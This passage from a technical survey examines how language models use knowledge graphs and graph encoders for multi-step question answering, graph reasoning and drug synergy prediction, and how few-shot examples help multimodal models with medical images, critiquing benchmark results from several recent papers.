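which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The system scores every passage separately, and this can be a problem when the answer depends on several passages. If a user asks how A is connected to D, the search may miss the passages about B and C that link them.

A knowledge graph stores such links explicitly. It consists of triples, facts that each join two entities by a named relation.

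### A question in two steps

Suppose someone asks, "Who founded the garden where the botanist Ada Morel worked?" Morel is invented, and so is this graph of six facts:

| Entity | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Morel | worked at | Les Cèdres |
| Ada Morel | born in | Lyon |
| Ada Morel | founded | Rhône Botanical Society |
| Les Cèdres | founded by | Paul Rey |
| Les Cèdres | located in | Geneva |
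| Paul Rey | occupation | silk merchant |

A plain search could easily miss the answer. The passage most like the question might be "The botanist Ada Morel founded the Rhône Botanical Society", which doesn't answer it. The useful passage might be "Paul Rey, a silk merchant, opened Les Cèdres in 1821", which doesn't mention Morel, botany or a garden.

A system with a graph would handle the question like this:

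1. Developers choose an existing graph, such as Wikidata, or have a language model extract triples from documents.
2. The system matches the name in the question to the entity Ada Morel.
3. It selects relevant facts, here the path from Morel through "worked at" to Les Cèdres and through "founded by" to Paul Rey.
4. It writes these facts into the prompt as text. (Some systems feed them in as learned vectors instead.)
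5. The language model answers "Paul Rey".

In step 4, some systems list the triples as they are, and others rewrite them as sentences. *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system turns a triple about Marcel Grossmann introducing Einstein to Riemannian geometry into a sentence about their collaboration.

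With six facts, the system could put the whole graph in the prompt. Wikidata5m, a graph that researchers use for testing, has over 20 million facts, which is too many to fit in a prompt, so the system has to select some. Choosing the wrong relation leads to a wrong answer. In the example, following "founded" from Morel leads to the Rhône Botanical Society. *Mindful-RAG* (2024) examined failures on WebQSP, a standard set of questions about the Freebase graph, and found that most came from poor reasoning by the language model, which often chose the wrong relation.

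### How systems select facts

Microsoft's GraphRAG is mainly for broad questions about a whole collection of documents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a language model extracts a graph from the documents, and the system finds communities, or groups of closely connected entities. The model summarizes each community in advance. To answer a question, it drafts partial answers from the summaries and combines them. This suits a question like "What were the main disputes among these botanists?" better than one about Morel's employer, since a summary may well leave out that detail.

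Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) and Think-on-Graph search a knowledge graph for particular facts. RoG trains a language model to write a plan as a series of relations, such as "worked at, then founded by", and then retrieves the paths that match it. Think-on-Graph needs no training. The language model starts at an entity such as Morel, looks at the available relations, keeps the few most promising branches and repeats this from each new entity. The method can change direction based on what it finds, but it has to call the language model at every step.

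Other systems train a smaller model to pick out a relevant part of the graph (a subgraph). Training examples are hard to find because datasets usually give the answer to a question but not the facts that justify it. Developers therefore often use the shortest path between the entity in the question and the answer, which can train the model to pick irrelevant facts. If the graph also recorded that Morel was Rey's niece, the shortest path would be "niece of", which has nothing to do with who founded the garden.

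*Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix this with a system called ReG. A language model chooses sensible paths from a set of candidates, and the retriever trains on those. ReG also arranges the retrieved facts into connected chains before putting them in the prompt.

The table shows some of the results they collected for WebQSP and for CWQ, a harder set of questions about the same graph. "Hit" is the share of questions for which the output includes a correct answer. F1 also accounts for wrong and missing answers.

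| System | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP hit | CWQ F1 | CWQ hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph (GPT-4) | – | 82.6 | – | 67.6 |
| RoG | 70.3 | 86.7 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| GNN-RAG (trained retriever) | 71.3 | 85.7 | 59.4 | 66.8 |
| SubgraphRAG (GPT-4o, trained retriever) | 78.2 | 90.9 | 59.4 | 67.5 |
| ReG (GPT-4o, trained retriever) | 78.8 | 91.4 | 62.3 | 71.5 |

These figures don't rank the designs reliably, because the systems use different language models. When SubgraphRAG used Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4o, its hit rate on CWQ fell by 10.5 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst systems in that column. The comparison also doesn't include a language model without a graph, so it can't show how much the graph contributed.

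### Relations missing from training

A retriever trained on some relations may fail on others. Zou and colleagues tested this on GrailQA questions with types of relation or entity that don't occur in GrailQA's training questions. They trained ReG on either GrailQA or a fifth of the CWQ training data. The table gives F1 scores on the unfamiliar questions.

| Version of ReG | Trained on GrailQA | Trained on CWQ |
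|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 75.6 | 67.3 |
| Facts arranged in chains | 80.7 | 71.1 |
| Chains and better training paths | 82.3 | 75.2 |

Both improvements helped. For the retriever trained on GrailQA, most of the gain came from arranging the facts in chains rather than from the retriever learning to generalize. Better training paths mattered more when the training questions came from a different dataset.

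Zou and colleagues describe this as generalization to out-of-distribution knowledge graphs, but all three of their datasets use Freebase. The test therefore covers unfamiliar parts of a familiar graph, which is easier than handling a new graph with its own entities and naming conventions. Some of the "unseen" relations may also have appeared in the CWQ training questions, since "unseen" only means absent from GrailQA's own training set. The table compares versions of one system on the same questions, so it doesn't show how much the unfamiliar relations reduce accuracy.

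### When a fact is missing

Knowledge graphs also have a long tail, with a few entities appearing in many triples and most appearing in very few. A graph may therefore contain little about the same subjects that language models have learned least about.

Missing facts are especially a problem for questions with several steps. If a graph contains 90% of the facts that questions need, and gaps occur independently, it has all the facts for a two-step question 81% of the time and for a four-step question 66% of the time. Gaps affect the standard benchmarks too. When Zou and colleagues left out the CWQ questions whose answers weren't in the graph, ReG's F1 score rose from 62.3 to 68.9.

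When a fact is missing from a knowledge graph, a system can sometimes infer it from other facts. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, tested six systems on this, including RoG and Think-on-Graph. They searched three graphs for rules that connect facts, deleted facts that a rule could supply while keeping the facts the rule needed, and asked questions about the deleted facts. On FB15k-237, which comes from Freebase, they deleted only about 3% of the triples.

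Scores fell noticeably in most cases. When the fact supporting an answer was removed, all six systems became less likely to give that answer, even on a graph of simple family relationships. Trained systems such as RoG declined less than untrained ones such as Think-on-Graph. In one failure, a system asked to name Ian Holm's spouse answered "Marriage", even though it had retrieved the fact that his spouse was Penelope Wilton, along with irrelevant facts about other actors' marriages.

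However, some of the expected inferences are only guesses. One rule concludes that a child's father and uncle are brothers, but the uncle could be the mother's brother. The researchers accepted a rule if its conclusion was in the graph in at least 30% of the cases where its conditions held. That threshold is somewhat stricter than it sounds, because a true conclusion counts as a failure if the graph lacks it. Zhou and colleagues also report checking that the questions remained answerable. Still, a system that declines to make such guesses isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

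Newer systems try to cope with gaps in the graph. *GR-Agent* gives a language model tools for exploring the graph and a memory for possible evidence. It did better than other untrained systems and about as well as trained ones, on both complete and incomplete graphs. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) tries to recover missing paths from the rest of the graph, and its advantage over other methods grew as the graph became sparser. Most of its remaining errors came from failing to retrieve the right facts rather than from the language model choosing badly among them. *Mindful-RAG* found the reverse two years earlier. The difference may be due to improvements in language models, though the two studies also used different systems.

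Some facts missing from a knowledge graph can't be recovered from the rest of it. In *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the paths that supported the answers. The system also became faster, but only because it had less to search.

### Errors, age and cost

Graphs that language models extract from text have gaps even where the text is complete. *OMNIA* (2026) describes a common case, in which the graph contains both entities and the relation but not the triple that connects them. For example, a model might read that Morel joined the garden Les Cèdres in the year Rey opened it, and record that Rey founded the garden but not that Morel worked there. Some systems reduce the effect of these gaps by using the graph only as an index to the original passages, so the language model can still read the full text.

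Facts also go out of date. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, argue that deleting triples at random poorly imitates the irregular gaps in real graphs. They instead built a test from real knowledge updates, which a fixed graph would lack. According to Wang, Hu and colleagues, most systems that build graphs from documents work from a fixed snapshot and must rebuild the whole graph after even a small change. They cite one newer method that cuts update time by 95%.

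Rebuilding is expensive. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, measured the cost of building graphs with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| System | Hours per million tokens | Cost per million tokens | Tokens added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 1.72 | $13.19 | 22,160 |
| HippoRAG2 | 1.19 | $2.85 | 3,229 |
| LinearRAG | 0.68 | $0 | 4,600 |

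At these rates, processing a billion tokens with Microsoft's GraphRAG would cost about $13,000 and take 72 days if done one piece at a time. LinearRAG has no model charges because it links entities without using a language model to name the relations between them.

### The graph or the fact?

Comparing a graph with a plain search that could supply the same facts shows what the graph itself adds. Fan and colleagues compared five graph-based systems with plain retrieval, using Qwen2.5 models. When the 7-billion-parameter model could search only once, the best graph system included the right answer in its response more often than plain retrieval on five of six datasets. Plain retrieval was about 1 point ahead on the sixth, a set of trivia questions. The graph systems' advantage averaged 27.2 points on the three sets of multi-step questions but only 0.5 points on the three sets of mostly single-fact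 questions.

The single-fact result suggests that it hardly matters whether the fact comes from a graph or a passage. But plain retrieval scored more than 11 points higher on both single-fact datasets for which the researchers report F1, which here measures how closely the words of a response match the reference answer. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which graph-based retrieval was 13.4% less accurate than plain retrieval on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, graph retrieval improved reasoning by 4.5%, but on average it took 2.3 times as long.

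The 27-point advantage on multi-step questions probably overstates how much graphs help. The graph figure is the best result from five systems, chosen separately for each dataset, while only one plain retrieval system was tested. The systems also appear to have searched different material. Plain retrieval used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph systems used only the texts supplied with the questions, which would contain far fewer irrelevant passages.

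This difference may not explain everything. In a later test on HotpotQA, where the model could search repeatedly, plain retrieval found the relevant documents about as often as HippoRAG2 (79.4% versus 80.3%) but led to correct answers less often (34% versus 42%).

ReG provides clearer evidence that the links themselves help. On CWQ, arranging the retrieved facts in chains raised F1 from 61.8 to 66.0 without adding any facts. This gain is modest compared with the advantage that Fan and colleagues report.

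In most of their tests, Zhou and colleagues replaced entity names with random numbers so that models had to rely on the graph. Scores rose substantially when they put the names back. They take this as a sign that models were drawing on memorized facts. That is plausible for famous people, but memorized facts wouldn't help with Ada Morel. Names can also show what kind of thing an entity is. For example, a model can tell from the word "Marriage" that the entity isn't a person, which it couldn't tell from a random number.

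None of these averages separates famous subjects from obscure ones, so they are only indirect evidence about rare facts. Xiang and colleagues also think standard multi-step questions are too simple to show what graphs can do. Asking who founded a company and where that person was born only requires finding two facts in turn, while explaining why the company failed in a particular market requires combining financial reports, competitors' actions and changes in regulation. They designed a new benchmark around medical guidelines and old novels to include harder tasks of this kind.

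### Can a search agent replace the graph?

An agent can answer the question about Morel without a graph. It can search for her employer, find the name Les Cèdres, and then search for its founder instead of following a link in the graph.

Fan and colleagues tested whether repeated searching makes up for the lack of a graph. Their agents included Search-o1, in which the model determines when to search, and two agents trained by reinforcement learning, one using graph retrieval and the other plain retrieval. The table shows the best graph system's lead, in points, over plain retrieval on two sets of multi-step questions.

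| How the model searched | HotpotQA, answer included | HotpotQA, F1 | MuSiQue, answer included | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 27.7 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 12.1 |
| Search-o1 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| Trained agents | 17.7 | 5.1 | 26.4 | 19.1 |

On HotpotQA, repeated searching removed much of the advantage of using graphs, and most of it when measured by F1. Graphs kept a large advantage on MuSiQue, whose questions tend to need more steps. The researchers conclude that searching agents narrow the gap, but their average results are only weak evidence for this. Across three multi-step datasets and two untrained agents, the average gap shrank from 27.2 points to 26.6. With GraphSearch, the one of those agents designed to work with graphs, the gap grew to 31.6.

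Using a more capable model didn't clearly narrow the gap either. When Search-o1 used a 32-billion-parameter model instead of the 7-billion one, the average gap over four datasets fell only from 7.8 to 7.2 points, and on MuSiQue it widened. But both models are much weaker than current ones, and the agents searched fixed collections, not the live web. A strong current agent with web access might plan its searches well enough to need a graph much less often, but these experiments didn't test one.

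Graphs and web search can also work together. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) trained an agent that searches a graph, then the web if the graph isn't enough. The agent searched the web more often as the researchers made the graph less complete. At every level of completeness, it did better than a system that filled the gaps from the language model's own memory, as one would expect if the missing facts include ones the model never learned.

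For occasional questions, an agent with plain search therefore seems the sensible starting point, because it needs no graph and can use new documents as soon as someone adds them. Building a graph makes more sense when a collection changes slowly and people ask many multi-step questions about it, as with a hospital's treatment guidelines, because the work of building the graph is then spread over many questions.

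## Can graph encoders help with unseen structures?

The knowledge-graph systems described so far mostly write the facts they retrieve into the prompt as text. This works for a short list of triples, but a molecule or a citation network is harder to write out, because text has an order and a graph doesn't. Suppose a graph has nodes A, B, C and D and edges A–B, B–C, B–D and C–D. We can list the four edges in 24 orders and start each edge with either of its nodes, which gives $24\times2^4=384$ descriptions of the same graph. A graph with ten edges has about 3.7 billion. Each description is a different sequence of tokens, and a language model has to learn that they all describe the same graph.

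A graph encoder avoids this problem by turning the graph into vectors before it reaches the language model. The encoder is usually a graph neural network (GNN), which gives the same result whatever order the nodes are listed in.

### One round of message passing

In a GNN, each node starts with a vector that describes it, such as the type of atom. In every round, each node collects its neighbours' vectors and uses them to update its own. This is called message passing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OOD-GraphLLM*, use several versions of the update for molecules, including one that works in two steps:

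$$m_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)}\max(0,\;x_u+b_{uv}),\qquad x_v'=\text{MLP}\big(x_v+\epsilon x_v+m_v\big)$$

Here $x_v$ is the current vector of node $v$, $x_v'$ is its new vector, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $b_{uv}$ describes the edge, for example by its type of chemical bond. The first step replaces negative numbers with 0 and adds up the neighbours' contributions to give $m_v$. In the second step, $\epsilon$ gives the node's own vector extra weight, and MLP is a small trained network. The order of the neighbours doesn't matter because the formula adds up their contributions.

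We can work through two rounds by hand if we make each vector a single number, ignore the edge descriptions, set $\epsilon$ to 0 and leave out the MLP. Each node then adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. We start with 1 at node A and 0 everywhere else.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | A, C, D | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
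| C | B, D | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| D | B, C | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |

A node's number first rises above 0 in the round equal to its distance from A, which is round 1 for B and round 2 for C and D. Information travels one edge per round, so after two rounds a node's number is unaffected by nodes three edges away.

### From node vectors to a prompt

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, describe how most systems pass these vectors to a language model:

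$$Z=f_g(X,A),\qquad T=f_p(Z)$$

$X$ contains a vector for each node's text, and $A$ records which nodes are connected. The encoder $f_g$ combines $X$ and $A$ into the node vectors $Z$. The projector $f_p$, another small trained network, converts $Z$ into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. These new vectors, called graph tokens, replace a placeholder in a prompt such as "Given this citation graph, which category does the paper belong to?" Graph tokens don't correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, so people can't read them.

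Researchers often compare new systems with LLaGA and G-Retriever, both from 2024. LLaGA gives the language model a sequence of graph tokens for a node and its surroundings, but computes the structural part of those tokens directly from the graph's connections, without a GNN. G-Retriever first selects a small, relevant part of a larger graph.

GNNs are attractive for unfamiliar inputs because their weights don't depend on the size or shape of the graph. A GNN that has learned how atoms affect their neighbours can apply the same update to a molecule with a new arrangement of atoms.

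But a GNN that can process a new graph may still give a poor result. Suppose no node in the training graphs had more than four neighbours. A node with 1,000 neighbours could then produce a sum far larger than any the MLP was trained on. Averaging would keep the values in range but lose the number of neighbours. The number of rounds is also usually fixed, so a network with five rounds can't connect facts ten edges apart. A GNN can also learn shortcuts, like any other network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Tackle Fundamental Challenges in Graph Learning*, note that some cities have grid-like road networks and others have radial ones. A model trained only on grids could come to rely on most junctions having four roads.

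### Counting the steps between two nodes

*Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HopQA, a test in which a model has to give the length of the shortest path between two nodes. The answers are whole numbers from 1 to 5, all equally common, so guessing scores 20%. There are 1,000 test questions for each of four graphs: the bibliographic database DBLP, a network of biomedical relations, the book site GoodReads, and citations between PubMed articles.

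The researchers also built their own system, S2GE. It selects up to 32 nodes around the two in the question and marks those two as source and target. It sorts the nodes by role, distance from the source and target, and number of connections, then turns them into graph tokens. During training, an extra penalty encourages connected nodes to have similar tokens.

Under strict scoring, the output must be a single number from 1 to 5 and nothing else. Parsed scoring uses the first whole number in the output.

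| System | DBLP | Biomedical | GoodReads | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, strict | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| G-Retriever, parsed | 23.2% | 45.8% | 41.3% | 20.3% |
| LLaGA, strict | 2.3% | 0% | 6.8% | 0% |
| LLaGA, parsed | 12.6% | 20.8% | 16.8% | 6.8% |
| S2GE, strict | 36.5% | 57.8% | 76.6% | 52.0% |
| GNN without a language model | 32.1% | 27.8% | 42.5% | 45.3% |

G-Retriever's zeros are partly due to the format of its answers. It wrote strings such as "3434", whose first digit could be right. Its parsed scores are well above chance on two graphs and close to chance on the others. LLaGA sometimes wrote sentences such as "The shortest hop count is 3.", which strict scoring marks wrong even when 3 is correct. Other times it gave no number, so its parsed scores are also low.

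When the researchers restricted the models to the five legal answers on DBLP, G-Retriever scored 46.7% and LLaGA 74.1%. LLaGA evidently had much more information about distances than its written answers showed. S2GE's score rose to 88.6%, which is puzzling because it already wrote a single legal number every time, so limiting its options should hardly have changed the result. Random sampling in the ordinary test might explain some of the difference, or the two tests may have differed in another way, so the restricted scores call for some caution.

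S2GE also had an advantage in training. Guo and colleagues trained its whole language model on 2,000 HopQA questions per graph, while G-Retriever and LLaGA used their released versions and their own training settings. The results show that training a model for this task helps, but not how much of S2GE's lead comes from a better encoder. On DBLP, S2GE was only 4.4 points ahead of the GNN without a language model.

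### Does the model use the graph?

Guo and colleagues tested S2GE with its graph tokens in the usual order (the readable condition), with the same tokens in a random order (the shuffled condition), and with no graph tokens. The table gives strict scores from one training run.

| Graph | Readable | Shuffled | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 34.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Biomedical | 57.8% | 52.7% | 57.1% |
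| GoodReads | 76.6% | 34.2% | 9.8% |
| PubMed | 52.0% | 51.3% | 19.5% |

The graph tokens made almost no difference on the biomedical questions, so S2GE's score of 57.8% isn't evidence that it uses the biomedical graph. Always giving the same answer would score only 20%, so the model must have used clues in the question itself, perhaps the names or types of the two nodes.

On PubMed, the model needed the tokens but not their order. It may have relied on which nodes S2GE selected. In a separate test, replacing the node selection method lowered the model's score from 52.0% to 25.0%. Removing the penalty meant to preserve connections did not change the score.

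Both the presence and the order of the tokens mattered on GoodReads, which is the best evidence that the model uses the graph. But removing the tokens also makes the prompt unfamiliar, since S2GE's training examples presumably all included them. Its score of 9.8% without them is worse than guessing, so some of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing information. On DBLP, shuffling the tokens gave worse results than removing them, and the model sometimes wrote long strings of 8s.

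On GoodReads, S2GE was right on 94.3% of pairs five steps apart but only 60.8% of directly connected pairs. A direct connection should be the easiest distance to find by following edges, so the model was probably also using other patterns.

HopQA's training and test questions come from the same graphs, so it doesn't test whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones. Guo and colleagues tested one kind of transfer by training a simple classifier to tell from one dataset's graph tokens whether two nodes were connected, then using it on another dataset. It was right 81–92% of the time, so the tokens preserve many connections in a similar form across graphs, but this doesn't show that the language model can use that information.

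Zhang and colleagues tested LLaGA by changing its instructions while keeping the graphs the same. LLaGA sorted nodes, such as scientific papers, into categories with an average accuracy of 84.3%. Rewording the request barely changed the accuracy, but replacing the category names with broader ones reduced it to 13.5%. When the researchers replaced the request with an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert, LLaGA still output a category about 97% of the time.

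Tampering with the connections reduced LLaGA's accuracy on two datasets from 89.8% to 54.4%, so LLaGA does depend on the graph. It seems to have learned to turn graph tokens into particular labels rather than to answer questions about them. GraphGPT also receives the text of the node it has to classify, and tampering with the connections hardly changed its accuracy.

Training LLaGA on more varied instructions raised its accuracy with the new category names to 89.9%, but the training included similar name changes. After this training, LLaGA responded to every irrelevant sentence by naming a category.

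### Larger graphs and different shapes

In *Less is More*, Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model needs a graph encoder. They trained Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, to count nodes, count a node's outgoing edges and determine whether one node can reach another. Every training example included solution steps written by a program. The training graphs had 20 to 100 nodes, and one set of test graphs had 140 to 160.

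The researchers compared four methods. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, adds small trainable matrices to the layers of a model that reads the graph as text. P-Tuning leaves the model unchanged and adds the same trained vectors to the prompt for every graph. The other two methods use graph tokens from an encoder, either alone or with the graph as text. The table gives accuracy on two of the tasks. The reachability task requires a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up.

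| Method | Outgoing edges, familiar sizes | Outgoing edges, larger graphs | Reachability, familiar sizes | Reachability, larger graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, graph as text | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| P-Tuning, graph as text | 99.6% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| Graph tokens and text | 99.2% | 87.4% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| Graph tokens alone | 76.2% | 15.8% | 95.8% | 25.4% |

On larger graphs, graph tokens alone scored about half the 50% that guessing yes or no on reachability would score. The researchers attribute much of this failure to the encoder's fixed number of node positions. Positions above 100 had no edges in training, so they resemble GPT-2's untrained text positions. The encoder was also a type of transformer rather than a standard message-passing GNN, so a different encoder might work better on larger graphs.

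The comparison with P-Tuning is the fairest test of the graph tokens. Both P-Tuning and the method that combines graph tokens with text leave the language model's weights unchanged and give it the whole graph as text, along with extra vectors. They differ in that only the graph tokens contain information about the particular graph. P-Tuning did better on larger graphs.

Another test used a shape missing from the training data, with each graph either one large ring or two separate ones. LoRA answered 99.8% of the reachability questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for graph tokens alone. On ring graphs twice the size of the largest training graph, its accuracy was still 88%. Those problems took 100 steps to solve, while three quarters of the training examples took 19 or fewer. On even larger rings, its accuracy eventually fell towards chance.

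This is much better than the DataAlchemy models did on new lengths. A likely reason is that the training graphs were more varied, with many sizes and seven general types.

New tasks were harder. When asked whether a node lies on a cycle, the LoRA model scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It often searched correctly but failed to stop when it got back to the starting node. After fine-tuning on 30 examples of each new task, it scored 99.4%, compared with 69.4% for graph tokens alone.

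### Unseen molecules

Drug discovery is a more practical test, because chemists keep making molecules with new structures. Wang, Yao and colleagues studied drug synergy, in which two drugs together have a stronger effect than expected from each alone. Given two drugs and a cancer cell line, their system predicts whether the drugs are synergistic or work against each other. In one test, they divided the drugs by scaffold, the core framework of a molecule. They trained the system only on pairs of drugs from one group of scaffolds and tested it on pairs with at least one drug from outside that group.

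A model can fail on unseen structures by learning a feature that only happened to accompany a drug's effect. Suppose most of the effective drugs in a dataset share a ring because one laboratory made them, but a small side group causes the effect. A model that has learned to predict effectiveness from the ring will misjudge a new drug with the same side group on a different scaffold.

Invariant learning tries to avoid this by comparing environments, which are groups of data collected under different conditions. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, apply it to graphs that link users to products. Their objective includes these terms:

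$$\mathbb E_e[R^e]+\alpha\,\text{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta R^e)$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\nabla_\theta R^e$ is the gradient that describes how this loss changes with the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the ring predicts the effect in one laboratory's data but not in another's, the gradients for the two environments point in different directions and the penalty grows. The penalty stays small if the side group predicts the effect in both, because the gradients are then similar.

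The method needs environments that differ. Liang and colleagues don't know the environments in advance, so they score each link by how stable it seems and group the less stable ones by similarity. But if the ring and the side group always occur together, comparing environments can't separate them, so the researchers also ask a language model to judge from general knowledge which links are accidental.

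OOD-GraphLLM uses a related but different idea. It doesn't pick out stable pieces of a molecule. Several GNNs turn each drug into a vector, which the system splits into two parts:

$$z^{\text{irr}}=W_{\text{irr}}\,z,\qquad z^{\text{rel}}=W_{\text{rel}}\,z$$

The first part is meant to describe the molecule in general, and the second to capture what matters for the proteins the drug acts on. The system combines the second part with information about each of those proteins, and a penalty keeps the results for different proteins distinct. It then adjusts the mix of GNN operations to suit the pair of drugs and passes the resulting vectors to a language model, together with text about the drugs and cells.

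The proteins may link molecules that look different. For example, vorinostat and romidepsin have very different structures but block the same family of enzymes. However, the separation isn't guaranteed, because no penalty keeps protein-related information out of the first part and the system uses both parts for its prediction.

The table gives the AUROC on unseen scaffolds, which is the chance that a system ranks a random synergistic pair above a random antagonistic one. Each of the four rows uses a different definition of synergy. CancerGPT is an earlier system based on a language model.

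| Definition of synergy | Best GNN-based system | CancerGPT | OOD-GraphLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.853 |
| HSA | 0.740 | 0.807 | 0.835 |
| Loewe | 0.789 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
| ZIP | 0.763 | 0.781 | 0.858 |

OOD-GraphLLM scored best on every measure, though only narrowly on Loewe. The GNN-based systems did worse than CancerGPT and, according to Wang, Yao and colleagues, no better overall than conventional networks. Some did worse than DeepSynergy, a 2018 system that represents drugs as lists of chemical features. Processing a molecule as a graph was evidently not enough for these systems to generalize to new scaffolds.

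It is unclear how much OOD-GraphLLM's graph encoder contributes. Removing any one of six components lowered performance, and one of the largest drops came from replacing the adjustable mix of operations with a fixed GNN. But the researchers never removed the whole graph encoder, so the gain over CancerGPT could come largely from other parts, such as training on drug descriptions.

The drugs may also be less unfamiliar than they seem, because the paper's language model, Galactica, was pretrained on scientific literature. One of the "unseen" drugs is 5-fluorouracil, which doctors have used against cancer for decades and which that literature discusses at length. Its scaffold was missing from the synergy training data, but Galactica's pretraining data probably included text about the drug. A newly invented compound would be a harder test.

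A second test split the drugs by size, with the heavier molecules in the training set and the lighter ones in the test set. OOD-GraphLLM again did best, but the result doesn't show whether the encoder works on molecules larger than any in training.

### Encoder, fine-tuning or algorithm?

An ordinary graph algorithm is the obvious choice for questions like those in HopQA. A breadth-first search visits all the nodes one step from the source, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. It gives the exact distance on a graph of any shape, and it takes a fraction of a second on the PubMed graph, which has fewer than 20,000 nodes. Guo and colleagues agree that algorithms are better suited to such problems, though they argue that the result still has to reach the language model in a form it can use. That is a concern for complicated results, but a distance is a single number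 that software can put in the prompt as text.

An algorithm needs a graph to work on, however, and many questions are written in prose. Shirai and colleagues tested such questions with PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles made of statements like "Tumpuses are rompuses." The base model solved 47.2% of the original puzzles. The LoRA model solved 99.8% when the researchers converted the statements into graphs, and 77.4% when the base model did the conversion. Most of the errors in the latter case therefore probably came from the conversion, and an exact algorithm given the same faulty graphs would have made many of them too.

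Fine-tuning makes more sense when a model has to handle text and structure together, but it can have side effects. Training on the graph tasks lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about Wikidata from 70.7% to 62.5% when it received the facts as triples. It reached 74.7% with a different layout and 30 more examples.

A graph with several thousand edges takes thousands of tokens as text, while S2GE uses at most 32 graph tokens. But this compression can lose information. If two questions with different answers produce identical input, no language model can get both right, however large it is.

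An encoder is therefore hard to justify when the graph fits in the prompt or an algorithm can compute the answer. It is easier to justify in chemistry, where no simple algorithm predicts synergy and a molecule's structure affects what it does. Running OOD-GraphLLM without its graph encoder on newly invented compounds would show whether the encoder helps there.

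## Can a model adapt to an unfamiliar task at the moment of use?

In the graph experiments by Shirai and colleagues, a fine-tuned model did worse than chance on a new task until it trained on 30 examples of it. People with an unfamiliar task often have a few examples too. They can put the examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged (in-context learning), or briefly train the model on them before it answers (test-time training). Some methods adapt using only the questions, without correct answers.

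### Examples in the prompt

In a 2025 study, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models that take both images and text. On 11 datasets of synthetic and natural images, such as recoloured digits, drawings and wildlife photographs, Gemini 1.5 averaged 81.6%, compared with 75.7% for the best specialized systems. On nine sets of medical and molecular images, it averaged only 45.6%, compared with 79.9% for specialized systems and the 38.3% expected from random guessing.

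The researchers considered three explanations for this failure. The first was that the models misunderstood the question. However, prompts with background on the field and a description of each category raised Gemini's average by only 1.4 points and lowered GPT-4's by 22.8. Several models also did well on a quiz about the prompts, though the quiz can't have been very hard, since the much older GPT-2 scored up to 6.7 out of 10.

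The second explanation was that the models' image encoders missed the relevant details. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The classifier identified 84% of skin lesions correctly, compared with 22% for CLIP without this training, so the encoder had evidently captured the details.

That left the third explanation, a weak mapping between the two. A model may be able to detect a shadow on an X-ray and describe pneumonia without having learned that this kind of shadow indicates pneumonia. If so, a few labelled images in the prompt should help. The table gives accuracy on simplified versions of the tests, with the same number of images in each category.

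| Images | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, eight examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 45.3% | 84.3% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| Chest CT scans | 50.0% | 59.1% | 54.3% | 81.3% |
| Skin lesions | 54.4% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| Tissue slides | 50.0% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Molecules (average of three sets) | 40.4% | 40.8% | 47.3% | 50.4% |

The mapping explanation fits the first three rows well but the last two less well, because the examples made little difference there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging whether a molecule is active takes more knowledge than a handful of examples can provide. The evidence for a mapping problem in GPT-4 and Gemini is also indirect, because the researchers couldn't test the models' image encoders, which are not public.

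In practice, the examples may differ from the images a user wants to classify. When the examples came from a different domain of the same dataset, the gains were only slightly smaller. Unbalanced labels did more harm. Gemini scored 79.0% on CT scans when the eight examples were split evenly between two categories, but 65.9% when they were split two to six.

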